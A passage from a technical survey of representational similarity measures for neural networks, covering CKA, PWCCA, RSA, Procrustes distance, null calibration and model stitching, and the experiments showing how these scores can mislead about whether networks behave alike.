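The probe's accuracy measures task information. Ding and colleagues didn't feed the reduced activations back into BERT to see whether its own predictions changed, so the test doesn't directly measure prediction agreement. The test also concerns sentiment, which BERT wasn't pretrained to output, and such properties are the most likely to be encoded in low-variance directions. PWCCA's result isn't clearly the best of the three. Deleting more than 400 components lowered the probe's accuracy by only five points, so most of them held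 little that the probe could use.

### Two seeds, or two layers?

The specificity test used pairs of BERT models that differed only in random seed. Ding and colleagues computed the distance from each layer of the first model to every layer of both models, then averaged the distances over five pairs. Under a specific measure, a layer should be close to the same layer in the other model.

PWCCA failed because it put layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of a model trained from a different seed than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, putting the two seventh layers closer to each other than layer 7 was to layers 4 or 10 of the same model. With Procrustes distance, the distance between layers exceeded the distance between seeds once the layers were four or five apart.

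This seems to conflict with the Transformer experiment of Kornblith and colleagues, in which PWCCA usually matched layers to their counterparts in the other network. But they only tested which layer of the other network was closest, and PWCCA can rank those layers correctly while overstating the distance to all of them. Ding and colleagues suggest this happens because CCA-based measures give a lot of weight to small, noisy components, which change with a new seed but are largely preserved between neighbouring layers of one network.

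This test is open to question because it assumes that training with different random seeds gives essentially the same network. Ding and colleagues say that this intuition needs refining, and their later correlation benchmark suggests that some of PWCCA's sensitivity to seeds reflects real differences in behaviour on unusual inputs.

### Moving points without crossing the boundary

Ding and colleagues found cases where a score barely changed although a probe performed much worse. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues looked for cases where CKA fell sharply with no loss of function.

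They start with a centred representation and make a copy. In the copy, a subset S of the inputs stays where it is, and every other input moves the same distance in the same direction. They prove that as this distance grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) × √D

ρ is the share of inputs that were not moved, and x is the activations of a single input. D is the participation ratio, (λ1 + … + λp)² / (λ1² + … + λp²), which estimates how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and p if the variance is spread evenly.

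When the shift is large, the copy's table of similarities between inputs reflects almost nothing except which inputs moved. CKA then measures how much of the original table this split can account for, which is usually little. The formula doesn't include the direction of the shift, so CKA falls just as far even if the next layer's weights are orthogonal to that direction and the shift has no effect on the network's later computation.

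In the extreme case, only one point moves and becomes an outlier. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 25 and a point that starts at average size, CKA approaches 1/9,999 × 1 × 5, or about 0.0005, as that point moves farther away, even though the representations of the other 9,999 inputs haven't changed. By the same reasoning, the squared normalised Procrustes distance approaches about 1.98 out of 2, so replacing CKA with Procrustes distance doesn't solve this problem.

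Davari and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a cube in 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 more from a second cube beside it, then moved the second cube away. Each cube kept its internal arrangement and the two remained separate, but CKA between the original and shifted data quickly dropped below 0.2. A nonlinear version of CKA also dropped, except at a setting so local that they consider it much less informative.

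They then recorded the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 training images in a nine-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They fitted linear boundaries that separated the ten classes with about 91% accuracy, then moved one class in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries. CKA fell quickly to zero, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions of the activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image also brought CKA down, but the image had to move much further.

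#### Training a network to have a chosen CKA

Davari and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they changed a network's weights instead of editing its activations. Researchers often describe how a network is organised using a CKA map, a grid that shows the CKA between every pair of layers. Davari and colleagues took a trained CIFAR-10 classifier and continued training it to keep its outputs close to those of the original network while bringing its CKA map close to a target they had picked. They increased the weight on matching the target map whenever accuracy on held-out images was within a small tolerance of the original, and reduced it otherwise.

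Davari and colleagues altered networks so that their maps of CKA between layers would match chosen targets. One target had a high CKA between the first and last layers, and another had a high CKA between all layers. Both networks reached their targets with only a slight loss of accuracy, although early and late layers of a well-trained network normally look very different. Some of the other targets were cartoonish pictures, and the resulting maps closely resembled them. The method also worked on wide networks, whose maps often show a large block of highly similar late layers. Earlier studies had interpreted this block as a sign of how wide networks work. Davari and colleagues removed it without substantially changing performance, leaving a map nearly identical to that of a thin network. The altered map persisted when they recomputed it on scans of lymph nodes, which look nothing like the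 CIFAR-10 photographs.

They examined the last hidden layer of the network whose layers they had made alike. The representations of one group of images, all from a single class, were now far from all the others. The theorem describes this kind of shift, which occurred even though they had not trained the network to produce it.

The evidence that behaviour stayed the same is mostly about accuracy, including accuracy on corrupted test images, where the average was effectively unchanged. Two networks can be equally accurate and still make different predictions. The altered network was trained to copy the original's outputs, which should have kept disagreement low, but a disagreement rate would have shown whether it did.

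#### Rearranging the units

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) changed how networks' units were organised while keeping the similarity scores nearly the same. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, 20 with ordinary training and 20 with an extra loss that pulled units with the same preferred digit towards the same pattern of responses. Both groups reached about 98.5% accuracy. Their average CKA with the ordinary networks was 0.976, and RSA and a Procrustes-based score didn't differ significantly between the groups either. But a measure of how the units are arranged by their responses fell from 0.958 to 0.502 with the extra loss.

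The rearranged networks also routed each digit through more specialised units, and they recognised slightly fewer heavily blurred digits (28.2% against 31.8%). That gap is weak evidence of different behaviour, because it is small and both groups got most blurred digits wrong. The comparison is better evidence about the units. CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance ignore rotations, so they can't show which unit does what, and claims about individual units need other evidence.

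Bertram and colleagues compared the full set of neurons recorded in a mouse's visual cortex with small subsets of them. For one set of stimuli, a nearest-neighbour classifier was right 80% of the time with a subset drawn from across the whole population, but only 20% of the time with a subset drawn from a few groups of similar neurons. Correlation-based scores such as RSA and CKA generally stayed near their maximum for both kinds of subset.

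### Does ordinary training produce such cases?

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately deleted the components, moved the points or added the extra loss. A defender of CKA can accept all of the results and reply that they show only how to manipulate the score, not that it misleads people about networks trained in the usual way. Davari and colleagues grant much of this. They write that they don't intend to cast doubt on CKA or on recent work that uses it, and that some of their transformations don't necessarily arise in many applications.

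The reply works well against the trained CKA maps, since a map shaped like a cartoon doesn't arise by accident. It is less convincing against the deletion test. Normal training doesn't remove 745 of BERT's components, but it may still produce networks that differ mainly in their small components. For example, the two CIFAR-10 classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues compared had little in common beyond their largest components, and differences confined to the smaller ones barely affect CKA.

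That reply doesn't apply to the seed test, because Ding and colleagues compared pretrained models without altering them. It also doesn't apply to a 2022 finding by Nguyen and colleagues, which Davari and colleagues cite, that the block of similar layers in wide networks comes from a few dominant data points with similar characteristics. Those networks were trained in the ordinary way, and a handful of inputs largely determined their similarity scores.

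In another experiment, Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained on random labels, which it could only memorise, and one with random weights and no training. The CKA between their early layers was high, whether or not the networks shared a seed. But the filters, the small patterns that each early layer responds to, looked drastically different, and linear probes on the three networks' layers differed in accuracy. The memorising and untrained networks aren't ordinary, but nobody had adjusted them to affect the score. A likely explanation is that even a random first layer preserves much of the similarity between the images, in which case a high CKA reflects the images more than what the networks have learned.

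Davari and colleagues urge particular caution with similarity scores when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as it often is with pretrained models downloaded from the internet. An auditor who compares such a model with a trusted one can't assume that its training was ordinary.

### The choice of inputs

A score can also change a great deal when the networks stay the same and only the inputs change. Neuroscientists ran into this problem with RSA. *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes two forms of it. In the "mimic" effect, two systems that rely on different features get a high score because those features happen to vary together in the test images. In the "modulation" effect, the score for the same two systems goes up or down with the structure of the test set.

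They demonstrated both with networks trained on CIFAR-10. One network learned to classify the ordinary images. Three others learned from the same images with one added pixel, whose location indicated the class. These three relied entirely on the pixel, classifying images perfectly with it and at chance without it. The normal network ignored it.

The three pixel networks differed only in where the pixel went. In the first, the distances between pixel locations matched the distances between classes in the normal network's representation. If the normal network represented cats and dogs as similar, for instance, the "cat" pixel was near the "dog" pixel. In one of the other two, the distances were unrelated to the normal network's. In the other, they were reversed, so classes that the normal network represented as similar had pixels far apart. When the test images contained the pixel, the first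 network's RSA score with the normal network was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The other two scored much lower. Without the pixel, all three scored low.

On images with the pixel, all three pixel networks always gave the correct label, so each agreed with the normal network on exactly the images that the normal network got right. All three therefore had the same level of agreement with the normal network, even though their similarity scores ranged from near the maximum to far below it.

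Dujmović and colleagues expected readers to object that this is possible in principle but unlikely in practice, so they repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing. They also replaced the pixel with a small patch. A network that looked only at the patch matched the monkeys' responses as well as a network trained on natural images.

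They then stopped fitting the pixel locations to a known representation. Instead, they placed the pixels according to the category tree of a popular set of test images, so the pixels for animate things were near each other, as were the pixels for faces. The pixel network then matched human brain responses as well as a normally trained network did, while random locations gave a significantly lower score. A dog and a cat are also likely to be more alike in colour and texture than a dog and an aeroplane, so they conclude that the mistake is "not just possible but also probable". Because they added the pixels themselves, the experiment makes the mistake plausible for natural images but doesn't demonstrate it.

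They recommend using RSA to reject models, not to select them, because a model with the right mechanism must reproduce the brain's pattern of similarities. But Davari and colleagues' results show that a low score is also a poor reason to reject a network if the question is whether it behaves the same way, because two networks can separate the classes equally well with very different similarity tables.

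#### Dogs and cars

*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that, in ordinary vision models, CKA combines how similarly two networks group categories with how similarly they treat individual images. If the test set covers many categories, the score depends mostly on the grouping of categories. Almost any competent classifier will separate dogs from cars, so a high score mostly reflects the fact that both networks are competent.

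To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that ten categories differ along nine directions with a variance of 10 each, and that two networks share all nine. Within each category, the images also vary along 500 other directions with a variance of 1 each, and the networks share none of these. The category differences make up only 15% of the variance in each network, but with enough images to rule out chance overlap, CKA is (9 × 10²) / (9 × 10² + 500 × 1²) = 0.64. If all the images come from one category, centring removes the nine shared directions, and CKA drops to zero.

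A competition at a 2026 machine learning workshop used this. Entrants had to choose 1,000 images that would give the lowest possible average CKA across about 141 vision models. Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes the entry that was in first place in late February, which used only images of dogs and their wild relatives. The team started with 6,250 photographs of 118 breeds and seven wild species, then used 25 stand-in models to search for the combination with the lowest score. The average CKA over all the models was 0.446, compared with 0.607 for the entry in 72nd place. The models were trained normally, so the reply about fooled scores is weaker here, but it still applies to the images, because the team selected them to lower the score.

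The same work found that the models most alike under CKA had the least capacity. *Dogs aren't Cars* argues that small models lack the capacity to form distinctive representations, so they rely on the signal that every competent classifier produces. The finding is in tension with the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that more capable models will be more alike.

Even without a deliberate search, the scores depend on the dataset. *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024) computed CKA between all pairs of 64 pretrained vision models on 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, flowers, aircraft and medical scans. The pairs' similarities on one dataset had an average correlation of 0.756 with their similarities on another. Scores on one dataset therefore predict a bit more than half of the variation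 in scores on another, which is useful, but the score is far from a fixed property of the two models. Similarities were most consistent across datasets for models trained without labels and least consistent for models trained on labelled categories. Results on aircraft and medical images agreed with results on few other datasets.

The link between CKA and accuracy also varied by dataset. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, models with similar representations tended to have similar accuracy. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, the relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. So shared categories don't guarantee a high score, even if they tend to raise it. The study compared only accuracy, so it doesn't show how often these models gave the same answers.

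Ciernik and colleagues also cite *Wild Comparisons*, by Brown, Shapiro and colleagues, which reports that scores computed on a subset of a data distribution can differ from scores on the whole distribution, but that the ranking of model pairs stays the same. Rankings may therefore be safer to report than raw scores, at least when the inputs come from the same distribution.

### Width and the search over layers

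Extra width inflates raw CKA between unrelated representations, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that it also inflates raw CKA between related ones. Suppose two networks would have a CKA of 0.25 on unlimited inputs. Under simple assumptions about the activations, their measured CKA is about 0.85 when they have four times as many units as test inputs, and it gets closer to 1 as the networks get wider.

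Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare all pairs and report the highest score. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 384 pairs, and the highest of 384 chance scores will be above a typical one. In a simulation with unrelated random activations, the maximum was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both effects raise their scores regardless of what they learned.

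*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both with a shuffling procedure called null calibration:

1. Compute the score as usual.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, so that each input is paired with a random other input, and compute the score again. Repeat this a few hundred times.
3. Find the threshold that only 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or zero if the score is below the threshold.

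In the example with a true value of 0.25, shuffled data would score about 0.80. Calibration gives (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25, or slightly less, because the threshold is a little above the average shuffled score. To correct for the search over layers, the researcher applies the same shuffle to all layers of a model, records the highest score each time, and compares the highest score from the real data with those from the shuffles. For CKA, the results closely match the formula-based correction in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024), but shuffling works for any similarity measure.

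The paper then repeated the Platonic comparison of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions and 204 pairs of models. Some of the models had eight times as many units as there were inputs. For each measure, it computed the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models:

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
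|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fewer models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry came from the models' size. The remaining 0.45 for linear CKA is not negligible, but the unbiased version shows no trend. Calibration removed the trend but not the similarity, since all 204 pairs were still more alike than chance on both kinds of measure.

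The overlap between nearest neighbours kept its trend after correction. It needed little correction, because two unrelated representations of 1,024 inputs share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours, however wide they are. The paper also found that the models don't agree on how far away the neighbours are. It therefore proposes the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. This is a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, because representations with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true.

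The reply about fooled scores does not apply to these tests, because they used published models and a standard set of inputs. But the tests don't directly address prediction agreement, because an image model and a language model take different inputs and give different kinds of output, so they have no shared predictions to compare.

Calibration also doesn't solve the category problem. Shuffling all the rows breaks the link between a dog in one representation and a dog in the other, so shared category structure still counts as real similarity after the correction. Shuffling only within categories would be a stricter comparison, and the paper recommends restricting shuffles this way when inputs come in groups.

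Like CKA, neighbour overlap is not very sensitive to small features, because distances between inputs depend mostly on the directions with the largest variance. In the four-input example, the inputs have the same nearest neighbours in the network that lost the label as in network A, but entirely different ones in the network that makes the same predictions as A.

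## Model stitching: using one network's activations inside another

Model stitching joins the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another and checks whether the combination still works. This tests how the rest of a network uses activations, which CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance can't measure because they compare activations alone.

Suppose f and g are two image classifiers. The usual procedure is:

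1. Cut f after one of its layers and keep the front. Cut g after one of its layers and keep the back.
2. Freeze every weight in both parts.
3. Put a small map T between them, so that an input passes through f's early layers, then T, then g's late layers.
4. Train T, and nothing else, on the task's training examples.
5. Measure the joined network's accuracy on new examples and compare it with g's.

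T is nearly always a linear map plus a constant. In image networks, where a layer computes the same features at every position, T applies the same map at each position. In a Transformer, it applies the same map to every token (a word or piece of a word). If the joined network is wrong on 9% of inputs and g alone is wrong on 7%, the stitching penalty is 2 percentage points. A penalty near zero indicates interchangeability.

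In the four-input example, stitching gets both cases right, whereas CKA got both wrong. The version of B with a CKA of only 0.0001 works with network A's readout without any map, so its penalty is zero. The version with a CKA of 0.99995 has lost the small feature s that decides the label, and no choice of T can recover it, so its penalty is 50 points.

### From "Franken-CNNs" to a measure of similarity

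Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching to find out whether networks with entirely different weights hold the same visual information. They called the joined networks "Franken-CNNs". The back always came from AlexNet, an influential early image classifier with five convolutional layers, which scan a picture with small filters. The front came from one of three similar networks. One had learned from the same ImageNet photographs as AlexNet, one from photographs of places, and one from a mixture of the two. AlexNet alone got 43% of the test images wrong. The joined networks' error rates were:

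| AlexNet layers replaced | Front trained on ImageNet | Front trained on the mixture | Front trained on places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 1 to 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 1 to 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 1 to 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 1 to 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without the stitching layer T, the error was above 99%, because the order of units in each network is arbitrary. With T, the first two layers were interchangeable regardless of the front network's training data, but the fifth layer of the places network was a poor substitute. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers encode images generically and later layers are more specific to the task.

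In a related experiment in the same paper, Lenc and Vedaldi looked for maps that would compensate for turning a picture upside down. They trained some maps to reproduce the activations for the upright picture and others to make the network give the right label. From the third layer on, the maps trained on labels gave much lower classification error, although the others reproduced the activations more closely. So a map can recover the right answers without closely reproducing the activations, a problem that came up again a decade later.

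In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used stitching to study whether successful networks learn similar representations. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces a network with its own incompatible representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after the novel's opening line about happy families, all successful networks end up with roughly the same representations. If the second is right, the early layers of one good network should connect to the later layers of another with little loss in performance.

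Their results mostly favour the second scenario. They trained pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers from different seeds, in several architectures, and could join each pair at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 points. This also held when the two networks had learned from separate sets of images. Networks trained without labels could replace the front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier with a penalty of up to 5 points. Even a network trained only to tell animals from objects had layers as good as those of a network trained on all ten classes, though only in its first half. CKA was far less consistent. In one comparison between training with and without labels, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the penalty never exceeded 3 points.

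Bansal and colleagues give several reasons to prefer stitching to a score like CKA. T can discard irrelevant activity that lowers CKA, such as a thousand random numbers added to every activation list. A stitching penalty of 3 points is also easier to interpret than the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8. The choice of T also determines which changes leave the stitching result unaffected. Shuffling the positions in a picture counts as a rotation, so it leaves CKA unchanged even though it destroys the spatial layout. A map that acts on each position separately can't undo the shuffle, so the stitching penalty rises.

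The stitched network's performance might come from T rather than f, since a powerful enough map could turn almost any activations into useful ones. Bansal and colleagues kept T simple for this reason and checked it by stitching in the front of an untrained network. The penalty was high, especially for late layers. They place the method between using no map and retraining all of g's late layers. With no map, stitching would fail even if the two networks differed only in the order of their units. Retraining would succeed too easily, and in their tests it sometimes couldn't distinguish a trained front from a random one.

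*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects CKA to stitching by showing that kernel alignment, on which CKA is based, can bound the error after stitching.

### Accuracy, agreement and direction

The stitching penalty is a difference in accuracy, so a low penalty is weak evidence of agreement. If g is right on 93% of inputs and the joined network on 91%, they could disagree on 2% to 16% of inputs. A low penalty is even weaker evidence about f's own predictions, because the test discards f's late layers.

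Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built a real counterpart to the cat-and-dog classifier with swapped output columns. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits, cut it in two, and rejoined the parts through a map T trained on labels shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. At the later cuts in particular, the joined network was about 99% accurate on the shifted labels, matching the original's accuracy on the true ones. The two networks must therefore give different answers on at least 98% of the pictures, even though they share every layer except T.

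Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore replace accuracy with a measure of prediction agreement. They compute the observed term in CAPA for the joined network and g, and plot it as they replace more of g's layers. The value is 100%, up to a rescaling, when no layers are replaced, and equals the agreement between f and g when all of them are. For similar networks, the curve should run smoothly between these endpoints. The plot puts interchangeability and prediction agreement on one scale, and a pair of networks can score high on the first and low on the second.

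CKA gives the same score whichever network comes first, but stitching results often depend on which network supplies the front layers. Bansal and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of different widths. Replacing the front of a thin network with the front of a wide one improved the thin network, while the reverse swap made the wide network worse. CKA between the thinnest and widest networks was 0.7 to 0.9, which indicates a difference but not which network is better. Similarly, the front of a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000.

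However, a gain from stitching is weaker evidence of a better representation than it seems. Smith and colleagues found pairs of networks in which each one's front improved the other, at least at some layers, but the two networks can't each have the better representation. They also got a gain by stitching a network to itself. The stitching layer T adds a little processing, trained on the test task, which can account for a small gain.

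### What training on the labels can hide

Bansal and colleagues mostly joined layers at the same depth. Hernandez and colleagues tried every combination of depths in all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small image classifiers. They found that a layer from f could replace any layer of g at the same relative depth or earlier, although they had expected each layer to be interchangeable only with its counterpart and perhaps its neighbours. Activations from near the end of one network, fed into the beginning of another, still gave around 90% accuracy. Networks with random weights mostly failed the same test, so T could not make just any activations work.

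This is odd if stitching measures similarity, since the first layers of an image classifier detect things like edges and the last ones hold little more than the class. Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. The class might be all that matters, in which case T only has to pass it along in a form that g's layers can process. Or T might produce activations that look nothing like what g's late layers normally receive but still produce the right label. They call this second explanation the hacking hypothesis.

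They tried to check it by measuring the distance between T's output and g's normal activations. For comparison, they trained a second map only to minimise that distance. The ordinary map's output was usually further away, but the gap wasn't large or consistent enough to settle the question.

#### Two ways to train the map

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found much stronger evidence for the hacking hypothesis. They compare two objectives for T:

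task loss matching: make the joined network give the correct label

direct matching: minimise the average of ‖T(f's activations for x) − g's activations for x‖ over inputs x

Direct matching uses no labels and finds the best T with a standard least-squares formula instead of step-by-step training. The joined network's accuracy is still the test, but T is not optimised for it.

Balogh and Jelasity began with a test that any similarity measure should pass. If you cut a network at layer 5 and join it back to itself at layer 5, T can leave the activations unchanged and reproduce the original network, so no other layer should match layer 5 better. They ran this test on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision Transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10, and also repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test of matching layers across seeds. The figures below are the share of layers for which the measure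 ranked the expected layer as the best match.

| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, Transformer | Different seed, ResNet | Different seed, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitched accuracy, task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitched accuracy, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Distance left after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

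Task loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Training always started from the direct-matching solution, which rates each layer as most similar to itself, so training on the labels moved T away from a correct answer. Ties may explain part of the failure, because when many layers give almost full accuracy, noise determines which ranks first. But a measure that gives distant layers the same near-perfect score can't distinguish them, which is itself a problem. None of the measures did well between Transformers with different seeds, so the assumption that corresponding layers should match may be wrong in that case.

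They then trained a separate detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike those the layer normally produces. After task loss matching, the detector could usually separate T's output from g's normal activations almost perfectly, even though the joined network was very accurate in most cases. After direct matching, the joined network was accurate only when T's output looked normal to the detector. These results are close to what the hacking hypothesis predicts, at least for image classifiers on CIFAR-10.

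Direct matching can be scored by the distance that remains between the activations or by the accuracy of the stitched network, and the two scores can disagree. In the four-input example, matching the version of B that carries s to network A gives T an exact copy of s but nothing from which to predict A's large feature n1, so T outputs zero there. The remaining distance is huge because n1 holds 99% of A's variance, yet A's readout gets every label right. For the version of B that lost s, the distance is tiny and the accuracy is 50%. Like CKA, the distance can miss the loss of a small feature that the readout needs, while the accuracy reflects it. Balogh and Jelasity checked both against the accuracy of newly trained probes on three image datasets. Across the tests they borrowed from Ding and colleagues, the accuracy after direct matching had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical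 rankings) of 0.67 to 0.89 with differences in probe accuracy. The correlation for CKA ranged from 0.49 to 0.93.

Athanasiadis and colleagues think direct matching is sometimes too strict because it penalises T for errors in directions that g's later layers ignore. As a compromise, they train T so that g's activations match its original ones at every layer from the join to the second-to-last. In most of their experiments, this gave higher agreement than direct matching.

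#### Colours, digits and birdsong

Activations can look normal even when they come from a network that relies on different features. Smith and colleagues showed this with coloured digits. In their main dataset, each digit had its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1. They trained one network on digits with random backgrounds, which forced it to use shape, and another on random digits labelled by background colour. Both networks were more than 98% accurate on the main dataset. The researchers then joined the colour network's early layers to the shape network's later layers, training and testing T on the main dataset. The joined network was more accurate than the shape network alone at every layer where they tried joining the two.

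A defender of stitching could answer that the test result was correct for the inputs used, since the two networks disagree on less than 4% of the main dataset. They would disagree on a 0 with a green background, but the dataset contains none. The result is therefore sound evidence that the networks' predictions agree on those inputs, but not that they use the same information, which is how researchers usually interpret it. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, describe networks that stitch together as having essentially equivalent internal representations.

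Smith and colleagues then ruled out the possibility that the colour network had kept some information about shape. They trained a network on plain patches of colour and joined its early layers to the later layers of a grey-digit classifier that was 99.0% accurate on digits, this time training and testing T on the colour patches. The joined network was 100% accurate on colours, wherever they made the cut.

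Then, without using f, they made up ten random lists of numbers, one for each class, and added noise to each to get thousands of "activations" per class. These also stitched into a digit classifier with no loss of accuracy. In an ImageNet classifier, accuracy was only about 4% to 5% at the two earliest cuts but 97% to 100% at the later ones, compared with 76% for the classifier on real photographs.

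This is less surprising once you know that ten random lists of hundreds of numbers are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear map can send each of them to any point you choose. T only has to send the first list to activations that g's late layers classify as a 0, the second to activations they classify as a 1, and so on. If the clusters are tight, T also sends the noisy copies near the same points. Smith and colleagues confirmed that tightness matters by adding more noise, which lowered the accuracy. In such cases, stitching detects that f's activations form one cluster per class, as they do in the last layers of nearly every accurate classifier.

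Some networks can't be stitched together successfully at every layer. Smith and colleagues joined the front of an ImageNet network to a network that identifies ten bird species from pictures of their songs, and trained T to sort ten kinds of photograph. The joined network was only 15% accurate at the earliest cut, close to the 10% expected from guessing, but 88% accurate when the cut was just before the last layer. The birdsong network is 78% accurate on its own task.

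Even a failure can be hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity argue that task loss matching gives good evidence when it fails, because the map was trained directly to reduce the task loss and still didn't succeed. Smith and colleagues are more doubtful, since they trained T for only 20 epochs (passes through the data) with fixed settings and may have missed a better map. A failure that persists over several attempts and longer training is therefore much better evidence than a single failure.

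#### Checking what each network ignores

Direct matching can also give high agreement between networks that rely on different features. Athanasiadis and colleagues joined an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to the front layers of a network that had learned to rely on a coloured pixel marking the class. With the pixel present, every way of training the stitching map T, including direct matching, gave high agreement in the deep layers. Both networks sort the pictures into the same clusters, so a linear map can line them up.

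Their remedy trains T on artificial pictures that produce almost the same activations in f's early layers as real photographs do. They make one for each training image by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the activations nearly match. The result may not look like the photograph at all. The training target is g's own response to the artificial picture. If that response is close to g's response to the photograph, T ends up as it would have with ordinary training. If it is quite different, T learns a wrong map, and the joined network's outputs differ from g's on real photographs. This only works when the target comes from g. When the target is the correct label, the artificial pictures make no difference, because f's activations and the label are both nearly unchanged.

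Under this "invariance-aware" version, agreement with the pixel-reading front fell to chance. It fell less for a front trained without labels, and least for one that differed only in its random seed. When the researchers trained T on pictures with an added pixel marking the class, which neither network had seen before, T learned to use the pixel under ordinary stitching but mostly didn't under the invariance-aware version. Earlier stitching experiments had suggested that classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs with tiny changes designed to cause errors) were similar to ordinary ones. The new version showed clear differences between them, and the resistant networks were most similar to one another.

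Athanasiadis and colleagues admit that they have no correct answer to check their method against, so they judge it by whether the results match intuition. The extra strictness also has a drawback, because the artificial pictures are unlike a classifier's normal inputs. Two networks could agree on nearly every real photograph and still score badly because they respond differently to noise. The method is therefore better at showing whether two networks ignore the same things than at predicting how often they will agree in use.

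### Swapping activations without training on the task

The experiments so far all concern image classifiers, and most of them train T on the task. In *Plato’s Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) test whether one large language model can use another's activations when it recalls a fact, and they fit T with a formula.

Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", a model will output "Berlin". Research on factual recall suggests that the model's early and middle layers build up a representation of the subject at the last word of its name, and that later layers use this representation to look up the answer stored in the weights. Cheng and colleagues take a donor model's activations at the word "France", convert them, and substitute them for a recipient model's activations at "Germany". If the recipient then outputs "Paris", its later layers have used the donor's representation to look up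 the answer in its own weights.

The conversion is a rotation plus one overall scale:

new activations = μB + s × R(zA − μA)

zA is the donor's activations for the subject, and μA and μB are the two models' average activations over the training facts. R is the Procrustes rotation between the two models' centred activations. The scale s is the ratio of the overall sizes of those centred activations, so that the result has about the same spread as the recipient's activations. The fit uses fewer than 5,000 facts. A map like this could in principle also carry a probe or steering vector between models.

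The experiment covered 12 base models (models without further training as assistants) from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers tested 20 donor-recipient pairs on 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors. They used separate sets of subjects for fitting, choosing the layers for the swap, and testing.

| What the recipient received | Share of swaps that produced the donor's answer |
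|---|---|
| The donor's activations, rotated and scaled | median 41% (34% to 46%) |
| The recipient's own activations for the new subject | median 55% (44% to 65%) |
| Controls, such as random or shuffled rotations | at most 2.2% |

The second row is the fair comparison because it shows how often the swap works when nothing needs translating. Even with its own activations for "France", a model changes its answer only about half the time, presumably because other parts of the network still carry information about Germany. Across the pairs, the donor's activations worked 60% to 93% as often as the recipient's own. Pairs from the same family did not always do well, with all five Qwen pairs between 60% and 69%, while two Llama pairs were at 85% and 93%.

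More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation. A small trained neural network and ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear map, were each significantly worse than the rotation in 11 of the 20 pairs and better in only one. Ridge regression tends to shrink its predictions towards the average, which may leave too weak a signal for the later layers. After the researchers rescaled its output, it was better than the rotation in four pairs and worse in three.

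Rotating activations from model A to B and then to C kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of rotating directly from A to C. A rotation restricted to the 256 largest principal components of each model kept 74%. These results are better evidence of shared structure than most stitching results, because nobody trained the map to produce the right answers. They are also in some tension with the "Aristotelian" view that models agree only on which inputs are neighbours. A rotation with one scale preserves relative distances, so the distances that matter for looking up a fact must be roughly the same in both models. However, the Aristotelian result came mostly from comparing vision models with language models, and these are all language models trained on text.

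Cheng and colleagues, however, tested each pair only on facts that both models recall correctly on their own. The two models therefore agreed on every test fact before any swap, so the experiment can't show whether models with interchangeable activations agree on predictions more often than others.

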